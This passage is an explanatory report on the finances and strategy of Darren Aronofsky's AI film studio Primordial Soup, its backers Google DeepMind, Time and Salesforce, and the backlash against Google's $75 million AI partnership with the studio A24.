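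The form is much less useful as evidence that anybody wants the studio's films. The SEC says it "contains little other information about the company" beyond names, addresses and some details of the offering. It doesn't show whether the studio has paying customers or makes a profit. The $11 million also doesn't show what the investors think the whole company is worth, because that depends on what share they received. If they got a tenth, they valued it at about $110 million, and if they got half, at about $22 million.

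People can think "The Flag" was dreadful and still buy shares in the studio because they expect its tools to improve or a larger company to buy it one day. Pearl thought investors were mostly backing Aronofsky himself, who is famous and whose film for the Sphere had been very profitable. That is a guess, but it fits the facts better than the idea that investors had seen an audience for the series.

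The amount is large for a maker of YouTube shorts but small for a film company. The full $15 million would not have covered the cost of "Young Washington", which was about $20 million. But if each of the studio's 14 or so employees costs $200,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the $11 million already raised would pay for them for almost four years, before any spending on contractors or software. The studio therefore probably wants to grow, and Pearl described it as staffing up.

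### What the studio did next

The clearest clue to the studio's plans is a page on its website that Pearl quotes, apparently a job advertisement for a head of studio. The page describes Primordial Soup as "an AI-native storytelling studio" and lists "branded content" among the things the studio intends to make. Branded content is film or video that a company pays for to promote itself, usually with more story than an ordinary advertisement.

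This is a more reliable business than free history films on YouTube, because the customer pays whether or not many people watch. It also differs somewhat from the mission Aronofsky announced in 2025. According to No Film School's *Darren Aronofsky Launched a Generative AI Storytelling Venture*, the studio was meant to work out how filmmakers should use AI and to make sure that artists led the technology's development. Plenty of respected directors make commercials to pay for other work, so commercial work can coexist with that mission. But a brand that pays for a film usually expects to approve it, so the artist isn't entirely in charge.

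Only one of the three short films planned with Google DeepMind, "Ancestra," had come out by the time the 1776 series began, and it is unclear what happened to the other two.

Aronofsky doesn't appear to have answered the critics in any detail. Gonzalez's July article on the fundraising quoted Aronofsky on the Lumière brothers and Edison, from a statement he had made when the studio launched more than a year earlier.

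### What did the backers stand to gain?

Google DeepMind has been the most open about its motives. According to Hassabis, it wanted filmmakers' advice on its tools and a way to test how well its models represent the physical world. Google probably also wanted a famous director to show other customers what its models could do. The early reviews can't have helped with that. The production could still have been useful to the engineers, since an artist who needs 40 takes for one shot learns about the model's weaknesses, but there is no evidence that the studio passed such lessons on.

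Time's documented gain is promotion, as it uses the captions to ask viewers to subscribe to both the channel and the magazine. Advertising income can't have mattered much. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per thousand views, the first episode's 85,000 views would have earned $425, and the tenth episode's 1,522 views would have earned less than $8. Time Studios more likely hoped to attract other producers who need a distributor, which is how its president described the business.

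Salesforce has explained its involvement the least. It may have wanted people to associate its products with creative work and AI. By June, the captions credited Primordial Soup and Google DeepMind but not Salesforce, possibly because its support had ended or just because Time had shortened the credits.

### Google's deal with A24

In June 2026, Google put far more money into a different film company, A24. Bonk (2026), in *A24 takes on Google money to build AI tools*, reported on 22 June that A24 was taking $75 million from Google to help develop AI tools for film production. The independent studio is known for distinctive, fairly low-budget films, including *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and Aronofsky's *The Whale*.

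A24 gets access to Google DeepMind's research and computing infrastructure, and the lab's researchers work with the studio on new filmmaking methods. Google gets no access to A24's films or data. Howard (2026), in *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*, reported that the deal runs for several years and described it as the lab's first with a studio rather than a particular filmmaker. That distinction is fair because Primordial Soup, though also a studio, is built around a single director.

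Many of A24's admirers were furious. The company had just had its biggest hit with *Backrooms*, whose director, Kane Parsons, openly dislikes generative AI. One artist told A24 that it was doing fine and didn't need Google's money. In *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside*, Bellamy (2026) called the company "a surprising new foot soldier" in a campaign against creative people.

Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and actress, objected more specifically, warning A24's directors to expect changes to their films against their wishes. She pointed to the version of *The Wizard of Oz* that Google helped to make for the Sphere, which she said added executives' faces to a crowd and undid the director's choices about focus. Under the deal, Google has no access to A24's films and so can't alter them, but A24 can still use the new tools on films it owns. Whether a director could object would depend on the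 director's contract with A24, and better tools would make those contracts more important.

Scott Belsky, who runs A24 Labs, replied that the tools "won't look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. He said better uses keep creative control with the filmmaker and help studios take risks. Prompted generation is a good description of how Aronofsky's studio made "On This Day… 1776", though Belsky didn't mention Aronofsky.

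His promise is easier to keep than it sounds. An editor could circle a lamp-post and have a model replace it with a tree. This wouldn't look like prompting, because the editor wouldn't type anything, and it would give the editor much more control than writing "a street with trees". But a model would still generate the tree, and it might have learned how from pictures whose makers never gave permission. People who dislike AI because it takes decisions away from artists might accept such a tool, but people who object to how the model was trained would have no reason to accept it.

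A24 tried again to defend the deal a few days later. *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that its spokesperson, Sophia Shin, called the deal a research partnership and said the company would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines". Aronofsky had justified his own studio, Primordial Soup, in nearly the same way, arguing that if filmmakers don't shape the tools, somebody else will. A24 is in a stronger position to make this argument because it has a successful business without AI and could walk away from tools its directors dislike, while Primordial Soup exists to use AI tools.

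Nothing in the announcements of the A24 deal indicates that Google was passing judgment on the 1776 series. Google and A24 presumably started talking well before June, and Google can work with more than one studio. Eight days after news of the deal, TIME posted the tenth episode with the usual credit to Google DeepMind.
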